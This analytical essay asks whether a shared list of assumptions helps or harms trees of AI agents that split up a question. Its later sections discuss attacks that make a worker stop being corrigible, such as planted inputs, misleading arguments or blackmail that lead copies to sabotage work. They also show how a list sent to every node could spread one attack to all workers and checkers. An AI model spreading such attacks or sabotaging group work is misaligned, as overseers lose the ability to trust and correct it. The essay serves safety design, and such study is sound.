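Agents can also misread information about other agents' work. When one agent took over from another, seeing the history of earlier edits made it more likely to overwrite them (30% of handovers, compared with 15% without the history). In the transcripts, agents often appeared to mistake the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as an existing feature and built on it. A record of what others did may therefore need to include why they did it, which supports keeping the reason field.

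### Checking the contract automatically

*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make agreements harder to ignore, in which several agents build a program from a written description. The agent responsible for a module publishes a contract that lists the module's functions, their inputs and the form of their results. The software that runs the agents turns this contract into placeholder code, so that other agents can immediately start writing code that uses the module. When the responsible agent submits the finished module, the software compares it with the contract and rejects it if there is a definite mismatch.

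They tested this on three benchmarks with several models. Teams with contracts had an average test pass rate 28.2% higher than teams that had the same plan but exchanged ordinary messages, and 10.6% higher than a single agent. The teams with contracts also shared findings about the code automatically, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the contracts. The teams that used messages seem to have had a lot to gain, since rework caused by incompatible decisions took 22.2% of their tokens, by a language model's estimate, and repeated exploration took another 26.8%.

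Part of this approach would work for questions. A program could reject any answer from the fuel branch that lacks the label "per year, in today's prices", but it couldn't check whether the worker had used today's prices. The check in Xue and colleagues' system has a similar limit, since it compares names, inputs and some data types without running the code.

### How common are missing agreements?

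Li and colleagues found their five missing agreements in a review of 1,062 runs by three coding agents. The table shows them beside other failures that bear on a shared list, out of 804 in all:

| Kind of failure | Instances |
|---|---|
| No agreed interface between agents | 5 |
| Brief left out part of the task | 23 |
| Handover incomplete or too long to use | 4 |
| Agents changed the same or related files without coordinating | 213 |

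Another 154 instances came from launching so many subagents that critical work ran out of time. On these figures, a better list of shared choices would have prevented only a small fraction of the problems.

One reason may be that the main agents often supplied an interface already. In one run, the main agent was rebuilding a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. It wrote the common code first, then gave each of 20 subagents its own files and the shared interface. The subagents had the shared information they needed, but the result passed only 92 of 440 tests because the main agent waited for the whole batch to return and ran out of time to fill the gaps and test the program.

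A main agent may also avoid the problem by making the shared choices itself. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, a 2026 study of repository construction, includes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol could choose whether to delegate. It wrote the code itself and used subagents only to investigate the program it was copying. When instructed to work in parallel, it had subagents write separate modules, which it then integrated.

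The figure of five may also be too low, since reviewers can easily miss a bad assumption that causes no visible error. The mismatch over file permissions that Li and colleagues found was easy to see because the first combined test run had nine failures. In another run, the main agent's brief left out a requirement about which information a package should make available. The finished package still passed every test, and the omission was found only by reading the full record.

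Li and colleagues also describe what can happen when a brief contains too much. A main agent combined findings from several investigations into an 80,000-character document. The subagent that received it repeated much of the investigation and ran out of time before producing the required file.

### When everyone reads a constraint but nobody checks it

A convention can work if every branch follows it, but a global constraint also needs someone to check the combined result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this difference with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The program could not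 meet both targets, so the agents had to choose a balance between them.

Teams usually caught fewer cases than a single agent with the same model. The shortfall was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most 5 with two less capable models. In some runs, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work, and every coder received it. In others, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the complete program and allowed to change any part of it.

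| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Safety specification | 15 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points |
| Both | 32 points |
| Single agent | 24 points |

These are averages over five models. Results with the specification alone varied by model, and only the combination reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Differences in this behaviour accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the specification's. The specification did not make agents more likely to test the whole program or notice the harm. The researchers infer that the specification helped by making coders more cautious within their own modules.

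The bus ledger has the same weakness. Sending A1 to both workers may make each more careful about what to include, but the parent still has to compare their lists of costs.

The team also built a system for recommending news articles, with similar but less consistent results. The specification and the safety lead each helped unevenly, while the combination came within a few points of a single agent on four of the five models. In a third set of tasks, which involved no programming, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with ethically dubious aims, and a language model scored the proposals for ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, the model with a clear gap between teams and single agents, an ethics lead closed the gap and adding a safety document improved the score further. This extends the finding beyond code, but the scores measured how ethical the proposals were, not whether their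 parts agreed.

### From code to questions

Some of these failures have no real equivalent in a tree of questions. On ParallACT's contradictory pairs, when each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination worked, the cause nearly always included both agents editing the same lines. Workers answering separate questions return separate texts, so they can't have this kind of conflict. The fall from 62% to 16% is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to the bus answer.

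The complementary pairs are a closer match. In 53% of their failures, the two pieces merged cleanly but used different names, inputs or forms of data, much as one bus worker returns a discounted total and the other an undiscounted one. Opus 4.8 fell from 86% to 57% on these pairs. Even these results don't measure how often ordinary subquestions clash, because Mediratta and colleagues chose only pairs that required coordination.

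In another respect, the results may understate the problem. Failed tests often expose a mismatch between pieces of code, but the city would get no comparable warning about its $42,900.

The merger's recovery in Chacón Sartori's experiment is also unlikely to carry over in full. That specification described what every method had to do, so the merger could write the class from it. The bus ledger records how to count and report the savings, but not enough to work out the fuel bill. If the root receives a bad fuel estimate, it can use the ledger to correct the format or discounting, but it would still have to ask for a better estimate.

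All of these teams were also small. Chacón Sartori used two workers at a time, as did Mediratta and colleagues, and Srinivasan and colleagues' programming teams had nine agents. None of the experiments sent a list down through several levels and combined the answers on the way back up. Mediratta and colleagues note that writing and open-ended research remain untested because those tasks lack reliable tests of joint correctness. Questions with numerical answers would be a practical place to start. Researchers could send a ledger of assumptions to the branches, the merge step, both or neither, and count how many final totals mix incompatible methods.

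## How does extra context change the quality of each local check?

Including the ledger with a step gives the checker about 450 more words to read. Those words may contain a fact the checker needs. They may also make the task harder, by adding text to search and rules to remember, or reveal which conclusion somebody hopes for. Researchers have measured each of these effects separately, but not with a ledger sent through a tree.

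### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought tested checks with very little context in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert, usually a member of Ought's staff, read a whole film review by Roger Ebert. The expert wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false, and built an argument for the claim either way. In the largest arguments, subclaims supported the claim, and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

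The judges had not read the review, and each saw only one step at a time. Some saw a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. An argument passed only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 of these argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

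Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the largest arguments, the method accepted 11 claims, and 10 of them were true (a precision of 0.91). But it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims, so its recall, the share of true claims it accepted, was only 0.42.

Even these figures overstate the judges' accuracy, because Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data. A step passed if even its most doubtful judge, roughly speaking, gave it more than 23%. Precision was 0.60 under two other settings that Ought reports, compared with 0.49 for accepting every claim. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought could not show that arguments with subclaims did better than arguments with quotations alone. The experiment shows that people with almost no context can catch some bad arguments, but it gives little reason to rely on their judgments.

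### Which of these mistakes could a ledger repair?

Some false claims passed because the judge saw only a quotation that was misleading out of context. In Ought's description of these cases, the claim is more than 60% likely to be true given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the full review as well.

For example, one claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and other parts of the review made this fairly clear, such as a mention that one of them had graduated from college. But the second expert could answer only with quotations of up to 200 characters, and no passage that short was conclusive.

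A ledger could repair this mistake. The ten-word entry "the activists are adults, and one is a college graduate" would lower a judge's estimate about as much as the whole review does. But somebody who had read the review would have to write the entry, and would have to foresee that the characters' age would matter. If it mattered to only one step, a note attached to that step would work as well, and the other judges wouldn't have to read it. Ought similarly proposed letting the second expert object in their own words.

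A ledger is less useful when the evidence is spread through the source. Ought gives the example of a review that never calls a film avant-garde but devotes two paragraphs to describing scenes that make it so. No short quotation conveys this, and the only short entry that would is the claim itself, "the film is avant-garde". A judge who received that entry would approve the step by repeating the ledger, without checking the argument. Under the looser pass mark that Ought used to study errors, its method rejected 12 true claims, and indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to 6 of those rejections.

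Judges also made mistakes when they had all the context they needed. In one case, they missed a gap in the argument for the claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer cared about the film's artistic treatment of history.

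Nine false claims got through under the looser pass mark. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of them, and eight contained steps that were too complex. Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three, all of which also had overly complex steps. A ledger of background facts alone might therefore have prevented few of these errors. Using smaller steps, or telling judges to look for anything in the claim that the evidence doesn't support, would have addressed more of them.

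The same distinction applies to the electric bus. Suppose the maintenance worker quotes a trial report in which brake repairs fell by half. Entry A5 gives the downtown route, so a checker who has it can ask whether the trial buses also ran in heavy traffic. But if the report is unreliable for many small reasons, such as new buses, a mild winter and an inexperienced repair crew, the list won't be enough and somebody will have to read the report.

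### Longer inputs

Most of the ledger is irrelevant to any one check, so part of the harm it does comes from its length alone. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted unrelated essays into short problems, between the necessary facts and the question. They also asked the models to copy out the facts and the question word for word, to see whether the models could still find them. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%.

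The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues also tried padding with blank spaces. Finally, they masked the padding so that the model could not use it and the only change was the greater distance between the facts and the question. With 3,750 masked tokens, the accuracy of Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B, still fell by between 1.7 and 11.3 percentage points, depending on the task. With 30,000, it fell by between 7.9 and 50 points.

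Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of padding rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when the model first copied out the relevant facts and then solved the problem in a new, short prompt.

These are old models, and even the shortest padding was six times as long as the 600-token ledger. Newer models can find facts in much longer texts. For *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) generated a reference work about thousands of fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, and gave five models extracts of different lengths. All five recalled facts almost perfectly from extracts of up to about 64,000 tokens.

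Eliav also asked the models to confirm false statements, a task that resembles a local check. One question stated that a certain star was 500 thousand kilometres wide and asked whether this was right, when the text gave 412 thousand. The models agreed with the false figure at most 8.3% of the time in any condition, but they declined to answer more often as the extracts grew.

| Nominal length of extract | Claude Haiku 4.5 declined | Claude Sonnet 5 declined | Gemini 3.5 Flash declined |
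|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 16,000 tokens | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| 64,000 tokens | 70% | 32% | 0% |
| 128,000 tokens | 90% | 22% | 4% |
| 256,000 tokens | not tested | 58% | 35% |
| 512,000 tokens | not tested | 79% | 25% |

In a tree of subquestions, a checker that declines to answer is safer than one that approves an error, because the missing check is visible at the parent question. The step still goes unchecked, though. Judging an argument is harder than looking up a number, so checks that require judgment may start to get worse at shorter context lengths than lookups do.

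Length alone is therefore a weak objection to a ledger of one or two pages, but it becomes a serious one if people let the ledger grow to tens of thousands of tokens or attach the source documents to it.

A designer could reduce the total reading by sending the ledger once and asking the checker to judge many steps in the same prompt, but judging many steps together may itself make the checks less accurate. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave models many items to process together, such as film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The models did these tasks well one item at a time, but their performance declined slightly with 20 to 100 items and collapsed with larger numbers.

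### More rules to follow

With a ledger, each worker also has to follow several instructions at once, and each checker has to look for several kinds of violation. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of this, a very simple one in which models write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. By May 2026 that result was out of date. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI, repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, and GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words even when there were 5,000.

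Including a word is an easy instruction because the model only has to do it once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 36 kinds of rule, including exact numbers of paragraphs, limits on word length and sentences that must get steadily longer. A program checked every response. Across 15 models, the average chance of following a given rule when there were *k* rules was about 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1). Each added rule cut the chance of following any particular one by about 8%.

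The chance of following all the rules fell much faster than the chance of following any one of them. With eight rules, the models followed any given rule about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, but even it followed all the rules less than half the time when given seven. Failures on different rules were nearly independent, so the drop was not caused by particular pairs of rules. Compliance fell most on rules that a model had to keep track of throughout the response and held up well on simple yes-or-no decisions.

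This suggests that entries in the bus ledger differ in how often a worker has to apply them. A2, which counts exhaust fluid as fuel, needs one decision. A3 requires today's prices for every amount, so a worker has to remember it each time a figure appears. Both are easier to follow than an instruction to make every sentence longer than the last, so Vasileva's percentages are probably much too pessimistic for a ledger like this.

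Even if a longer list makes no single entry harder to follow, it gives each worker more entries to break. Suppose a worker follows each entry 98% of the time, failures are independent, and every entry applies to every node. With six entries, about 11% of workers break at least one, or about 89 of the tree's 781 nodes. With twelve entries, about 22% do, or about 168 nodes.

Eliav tested up to 160 rules, most of them about words to include or avoid, and found a steeper decline. Claude Sonnet 5 satisfied every rule in 94% of responses with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. Presenting the rules as a list, a table or prose made little difference, except for one model that did badly with tables and prose.

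The number of rules a model can follow also depends on how often they apply. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave an older model, GPT-4o mini, rules for replacing certain words in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only about 18 when every word needed replacing. A long ledger may therefore do less harm if only a few entries come up in each node's work.

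But the node must still find the few assumptions it needs. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to a long list of assumptions in *RuleWeaver*. They wrote scenarios that depended on five rules, some with exceptions or conflicts, and asked models to answer a question and cite the rules they had used. For three models, they varied whether the five rules came alone or in a pool of 100 or 200. MiniMax-M2.7 declined most clearly. The share of relevant rules it cited fell from 84.8% with the five alone to 58.5% in the pool of 200, and its average answer score fell from 40.5 to 25.4 out of 100.

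The score of 40.5 came with no irrelevant rules, so finding the right entry was only part of the difficulty. Models also often misapplied rules they had found or failed to carry a conclusion from one step to the next. Yu and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so current systems might do better.

Workers are also less likely to follow the rules they most need, which are the ones that go against their habits. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 25 to 35 rules per task, and identified many of the rules that went against an agent's habits by running tasks without them. The 12 models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of all the rules that came up, but every model did worse on the ones that went against its habits, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. A ledger entry changes nothing if the worker would have done the same anyway.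 If the maintenance worker discounts by habit, A4 has to overcome that habit, while the fuel worker may appear to follow A4 without having read it.

Conflicts between entries also make each check harder. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* that models did worse as the number of instructions grew, partly because of tension between the instructions. They also built a tool that scores how much a set of instructions conflicts. A parent could run a similar tool on the ledger before sending it out.

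Most of this evidence is about workers, but long lists can also mislead checkers. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested models with up to ten instructions at once and found that the share of responses satisfying all of them fell steadily as instructions were added. According to Kutomanov's summary of this work, with ten instructions a language model judge put the success rate at 65.7%, while a program that tested each instruction put it at 21.3%. A checker that asks only whether an answer follows the ledger as a whole may therefore approve many answers that don't. Where possible, a program should check matters of form, such as whether the answer is a yearly figure. For the rest, a checker could judge one entry at a time, which requires more checks but keeps each one small.

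### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects keep standing instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agents read before every task. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They ran four coding agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark, and on 138 new tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files averaged 641 words, somewhat longer than the 600-token ledger. The researchers tested each agent with no file, with an AI-generated file and, on the new tasks, with the developers' own file.

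| Tasks | File | Change in tasks solved | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | AI-generated | −0.5 points | 20% |
| New tasks | AI-generated | −2 points | 23% |
| New tasks | Developers' own | +2.4 points | up to 19% |

None of these changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. (*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) says the same study found lower success rates, but the study's current version doesn't support this.) *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness on three Python projects, though it could not rule out a gain of up to about 10 to 15 points.

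The files failed even though agents followed them. Agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, and GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens, but the extra work seldom changed whether the task succeeded. Many of the files described how the project was organised, but these descriptions did not help agents reach the relevant code any sooner.

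A ledger would probably have the same kind of drawback. If the scope field is missing, a worker estimating brake repairs may spend time considering exhaust fluid because A2 mentions it. The results are less informative about a ledger's benefit, because each task was done by a single agent that had no others to agree with, and the tests checked whether the code worked, not whether it followed the project's conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend reserving the files for specific requirements, such as unusual conventions, that an agent could not find elsewhere. Following that advice would keep A2 and A4 in the bus ledger but exclude a general introduction to the city's transport system.

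### What isolation protects

Extra context can also do harm by revealing to a worker what answer somebody wants. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in a model from the time of Claude 1.3, examining whether the reasoning a model writes down is what leads to its answer. If it isn't, a checker can approve every step without learning why the model reached its conclusion.

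The study compared three ways of answering 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step in one context. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote and answered subquestions, also in one context. In factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question or the other subquestions. It saw earlier answers only if they were quoted in the subquestion. It then used all the answers to choose a final one.

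To measure how much the model ignored its own reasoning, the researchers altered what it had written. In one test, they inserted a mistake into a step, let the model continue, and checked whether its final answer changed. If it rarely changed, the model could not have been relying much on the reasoning. In another, they cut the reasoning short and recorded how much of it the model needed to reach its usual answer. The model needed the most when it used factored decomposition.

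One test of biased reasoning added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned this suggestion in the reasoning examined, so any loss of accuracy showed that something unstated had influenced the model.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one context | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
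| Subquestions, one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions, fresh contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions made the model rely more on its reasoning, but protecting it from the suggestion required fresh contexts. Using them lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary chain of thought. Fresh contexts also did not have an advantage against every kind of bias. When the researchers arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always "A", all three methods were about equally unaffected.

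Some of the lost accuracy may have come from subquestions that made no sense alone. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that couldn't be answered without the original question, and sometimes asked it again without fixing it. A ledger that defined the terms might recover part of the loss. But it could also bring back the bias, because it puts the same text into every context, including the checkers'. The researchers point out that fresh contexts protect the model only if the subquestions don't contain the biasing feature.

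This was one model from 2023, and newer ones may resist suggestions better. Eliav's models rarely agreed with a false figure, but in those tests the correct figure was in the text, whereas the bus workers have to make estimates they can't check against a text. Eliav also describes two other experiments from 2026. In one, with 38 real users, models agreed more with a user's earlier views as they accumulated more of that user's conversations and memories. In the other, which covered six models and about 80,000 trials, a longer earlier conversation reliably increased agreement only in smaller models. Whether that conversation contained mostly agreement or mostly correction had a much larger effect. On this evidence, a designer should worry more about the suggestions in the ledger than about its length.

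### Entries that give away the wanted answer

Suppose the mayor has already promised electric buses. Nobody would write "conclude that the bus pays for itself" in the ledger, but the preference could still affect how somebody words the entries:

| Entry that favours the electric bus | Neutral version |
|---|---|
| Allow for the high cost of repairing ageing diesel buses | Estimate repairs for both kinds of bus over the same 12 years |
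| Assume that diesel will keep getting more expensive | Use the same published forecast for diesel and electricity prices |
| Choose a discount rate that reflects the bus's long-term value | Report yearly savings and leave discounting to the root |

Each entry on the left could influence a worker's estimate without appearing in the worker's reasoning. A local check might miss this because the checker would have the same ledger, and an estimate at the favourable end of a plausible range would look as if the worker had followed the ledger carefully.

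The entries on the right give workers a method for the estimate without suggesting what the result should be. While writing each entry, the parent could ask whether the wording would be the same if the city hoped to keep its diesel buses. It could also give the finished ledger, without the question, to several fresh models and ask each one which answer the writer seems to want. If they guess correctly, the parent should revise the wording.

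The reason field needs particular care. "The depot buys it along with the diesel" explains A2 without mentioning the result. If the reason were "This makes the comparison fairer to electric buses", every worker would learn which side the writer thinks is at a disadvantage.

A list of assumptions can be neutrally worded and still be biased in what it includes. For example, it might describe five costs of diesel buses in even language but omit the charger that electric buses need. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' best method still lost 9.2 points when the user suggested an answer, perhaps because the suggestion was in the model's context both when it wrote the subquestions and when it combined the answers. The parent that writes the list also has the original question in its context, so it could be biased in the same way. One precaution would be to have a separate worker draft the list from the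 subquestions alone.

Plain facts can also bias a worker's estimate. The bus ledger leaves out the fact that the electric bus costs $220,000 more. If that were included, the worker answering the fuel subquestion could work out roughly how much the bus must save to pay for itself, and might settle on an estimate that reaches that figure. Only the root needs the price, so the parent should leave it out of the list.

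## Does sending the list to every node undo the safety argument for small contexts?

Leaving the price of the bus out of the list makes it harder for a worker to guess which answer somebody wants. But Christiano's safety argument for small contexts also requires that a worker usually can't tell which larger question its own question came from, and a list written for one particular question tends to reveal that.

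### Breaking up a message that could corrupt a worker

The safety argument concerns attacks, which are sequences of messages that make a worker stop being corrigible. Christiano calls a worker corrigible if it is honest, follows instructions, volunteers useful information and helps the group to notice its mistakes. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, suggests that an attack could be a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail. The first worker might go wrong by chance, or because someone had planted an attack in the input. Either way, it could then try to pass the attack on to other workers.

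Voting doesn't help here. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), a summary that Christiano endorsed, distinguishes reliability amplification from security amplification. Reliability amplification combines workers who are right, say, 80% of the time into a group that is almost always right. It removes only random errors, and an argument that persuades one copy of a person to sabotage the work will persuade ten copies just as well. Security amplification combines workers into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

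Christiano's plan for this depends on splitting queries. Suppose that every query has a measurable complexity, that the simplest attack on a single worker has complexity *k*ᴬ, and that the group can split any query until only basic queries remain, which have complexity *k*⁰ and are too simple to split further. If *k*⁰ is below *k*ᴬ, the basic queries are all safe. The group can then break up a query as complex as an attack so that each worker sees only harmless pieces. (A procedure called meta-execution is supposed to let the group do this without anyone reading the whole query.) An attack on the group therefore has to be more complex than the simplest attack on one worker. Building a group out of such groups raises the required complexity again, and Christiano hoped that after enough rounds no feasible attack would remain.

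### Measuring complexity in bits

To define complexity, Christiano imagines picking queries at random by a mixture of harmless strategies, such as typing random characters or asking about events in one's own life. If this process produces a query Q with probability µ(Q), the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

The unit of complexity is the bit when logarithms are base 2. A query that turns up once in 1,024 random draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and each additional bit makes a query half as likely. Complexity measures how much searching it would take to find the query by drawing at random.

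The most important strategy in the mixture, used half the time, is to draw a random query and return one of the subqueries that come up in answering it. A subquery that many queries share is therefore fairly likely to be returned, and so fairly simple. Christiano's example is asking when some event happened, which might come up in working out whether the event helped to cause the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu.

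Suppose that each parent query has N subqueries, and that Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the parents that lead to the subquery Q′. Then

µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

The 2 appears because the process uses this strategy half the time, and the N because it then picks this subquery out of N. Other strategies might also produce Q′, so its true probability is higher than the figure on the right.

Now suppose that M parents share the subquery, that all of them are equally likely, and that Q is one of them. The sum is then M times µ(Q), and taking logarithms gives

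k(Q′) < k(Q) − log₂ M + log₂ 2N

This guarantees that the subquery is simpler than its parent as long as M is at least 2N. With 16 subqueries, 2N is 32, so each subquery has to discard about 5 bits of information about its parent, which means that someone who sees only the subquery must be left with at least 32 equally likely guesses about its parent. If the parents are not equally likely, none of them can account for more than 1/(2N) of the total probability.

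Christiano regarded all this as provisional. He wrote, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use", and expected that somebody could find a better one. He thought a better definition would need a way of splitting questions that connects any small set of subquestions to a much larger set of possible parents. Calculations that use his definition are therefore better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size.

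### The effect of adding a ledger

Christiano did not apply the measure to a shared list. What follows is an inference from his bound, not a result of his.

With a broadcast, the worker reads the subquery and the ledger together. A parent that would lead to the same subquery but a different ledger is no longer a possible source of the message. If only one in 2^*b* of the M parents fits the ledger, then the ledger reveals *b* bits about the parent. The number of possible parents falls to M / 2^*b*, and the bound becomes

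k(Q′ with ledger) < k(Q) − log₂ M + *b* + log₂ 2N

So each bit the ledger reveals adds a bit to the bound. Suppose the root of the bus tree asks a worker what $24,000 a year for 12 years is worth at a discount rate of 3%. The same sum could come up in questions about boilers, office leases or solar panels. Assume there are 1,024 equally likely parents, with 16 subqueries each. These counts and the others in this table are invented to show how the bound changes as the root adds entries from the bus ledger.

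| What the worker reads | Parents still possible | Bits revealed | What the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subquery alone | 1,024 | 0 | At least 5 bits simpler than the parent |
| Also A3, on using today's prices | 512 | 1 | At least 4 bits simpler |
| Also A2, on diesel exhaust fluid | 32 | 5 | Almost nothing: any reduction may be negligible |
| Also A5, on the downtown route | 1 | 10 | No reduction: up to 5 bits more complex |

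With these numbers, five revealed bits use up the whole margin. This worker doesn't need any of the three entries to do the sum.

Without the guarantee, the designer loses a reason to believe that splitting the question has made every message too simple to be an attack. This does not show that the worker is in danger. The message may be simpler than the upper bound allows, and even a very complex message is usually harmless, as the bus ledger is.

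Whatever M and N are, a random message can't contain both the ledger and a particular subquery more often than it contains the ledger. So if a certain ledger appeared in one in 2⁶⁰ random messages, the definition would give every message that included it a complexity of at least 60 bits, however trivial the subquery. Christiano's queries are supposed to keep getting simpler on the way down the tree, but with a full broadcast they can't get simpler than the ledger.

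Some entries reveal much more than others about the original question. An entry saying to use today's prices reveals little because it would suit nearly any question about costs, but one that gives the downtown route and its 40,000 miles a year nearly identifies the city's question. An entry that accompanied every possible question would reveal nothing.

### Ten words or a day's reading

How much this matters depends on how much each worker would read anyway. Saunders noticed that Christiano's writings suggested two quite different versions of the overseer, Christiano's term for the person at each node. A *high-bandwidth* overseer accepts any request in ordinary language and has between 15 minutes and a day to handle it, reading as much of the input as time allows. A *low-bandwidth* overseer accepts only messages from a fixed, finite set, including both the question and the answers to subqueries.

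Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) would not include an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt unsafe with numbers like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits) and was unsure where in between the attacks would begin.

He chose the lower figure partly because people could test it. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce 2 million. He also suspected that a little deliberate searching would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. On that guess, a year's work by ten people is equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random queries, which is a negligible fraction of 10³⁰. Both thresholds are one researcher's intuitions about human beings, and the right figures for a language model could be very different.

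Saunders worked out roughly how much content fits within these limits:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The six statements in the bus ledger total 50 words, not counting the reasons, scopes or question. A2 alone ("Count diesel exhaust fluid as fuel") would use six of the ten words that Christiano felt safe with. Almost any ledger written for a particular task therefore exceeds the limit of the low-bandwidth version.

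Saunders points out that the set of inputs is finite, so one could record a person's response to every possible message and replace the person with the resulting lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of such lookups could accomplish a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could. A ledger that the parent writes while working on a new question would not be in the table, and nobody would have tested how a worker responds to it.

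Some entries can get around this, because the limit applies to the number of possible messages and not to their length, so a long text that never changes adds nothing to the count. Saunders has described an arrangement in which safety researchers write a manual on how to split questions, and the person at each node studies it before starting work. The researchers can then test people who have read it. General conventions, such as stating amounts in today's prices, could go into such a manual.

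A parent could also choose from a fixed menu, though the menu would not include the downtown route. Ten conventions with two options each give 1,024 possible ledgers, which use 10 of the 27 bits and leave room for about 98,000 different questions. That is very few, but a worker can still have some shared conventions without giving up the low-bandwidth limit.

A high-bandwidth overseer can easily read a two-page ledger, but this version doesn't have the security argument in the first place. As the number of copies grows, so does the chance that one of them goes wrong, and a copy that can send long messages can easily spread whatever corrupted it. Saunders reads Christiano as implying that a high-bandwidth overseer would probably go wrong after enough rounds of amplification. Christiano thought other methods might still secure this version, such as training the final model to behave acceptably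 even in the worst case.

Nearly all practical systems are high-bandwidth. Ought's workers have 15 minutes each, and the 300-token questions in the tree of 781 nodes are already about 225 words long. These systems never had the guarantee that comes with small contexts, so a ledger can't undo it. But designers should not claim Christiano's argument for them on the grounds that each worker sees "only a little". Saunders warns about a similar mistake: people find high-bandwidth oversight plausible because it resembles ordinary teamwork, and then also count Christiano's optimism in its favour, although that optimism was mainly about the low-bandwidth version.

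### One message that reaches every node

Sending a ledger to every node can still make a high-bandwidth tree less secure. Without a ledger, a harmful message has to spread through answers and subquestions. If someone plants it in a question at the bottom of the 781-node tree, one worker reads it. To go further, it has to survive in that worker's answer and then in the answers of the nodes above, and there are only four of those on the way to the root. A node that goes wrong can also write bad subquestions, but only for the branches below it. A harmful ledger entry, however, reaches all 781 nodes in the same words.

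The list also reaches the workers who check steps. A second worker's check protects against an attack only if that worker might react differently from the first, and here both have read the same text. An attack in the list could therefore make many workers fail in the same way instead of just one, and a parent could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

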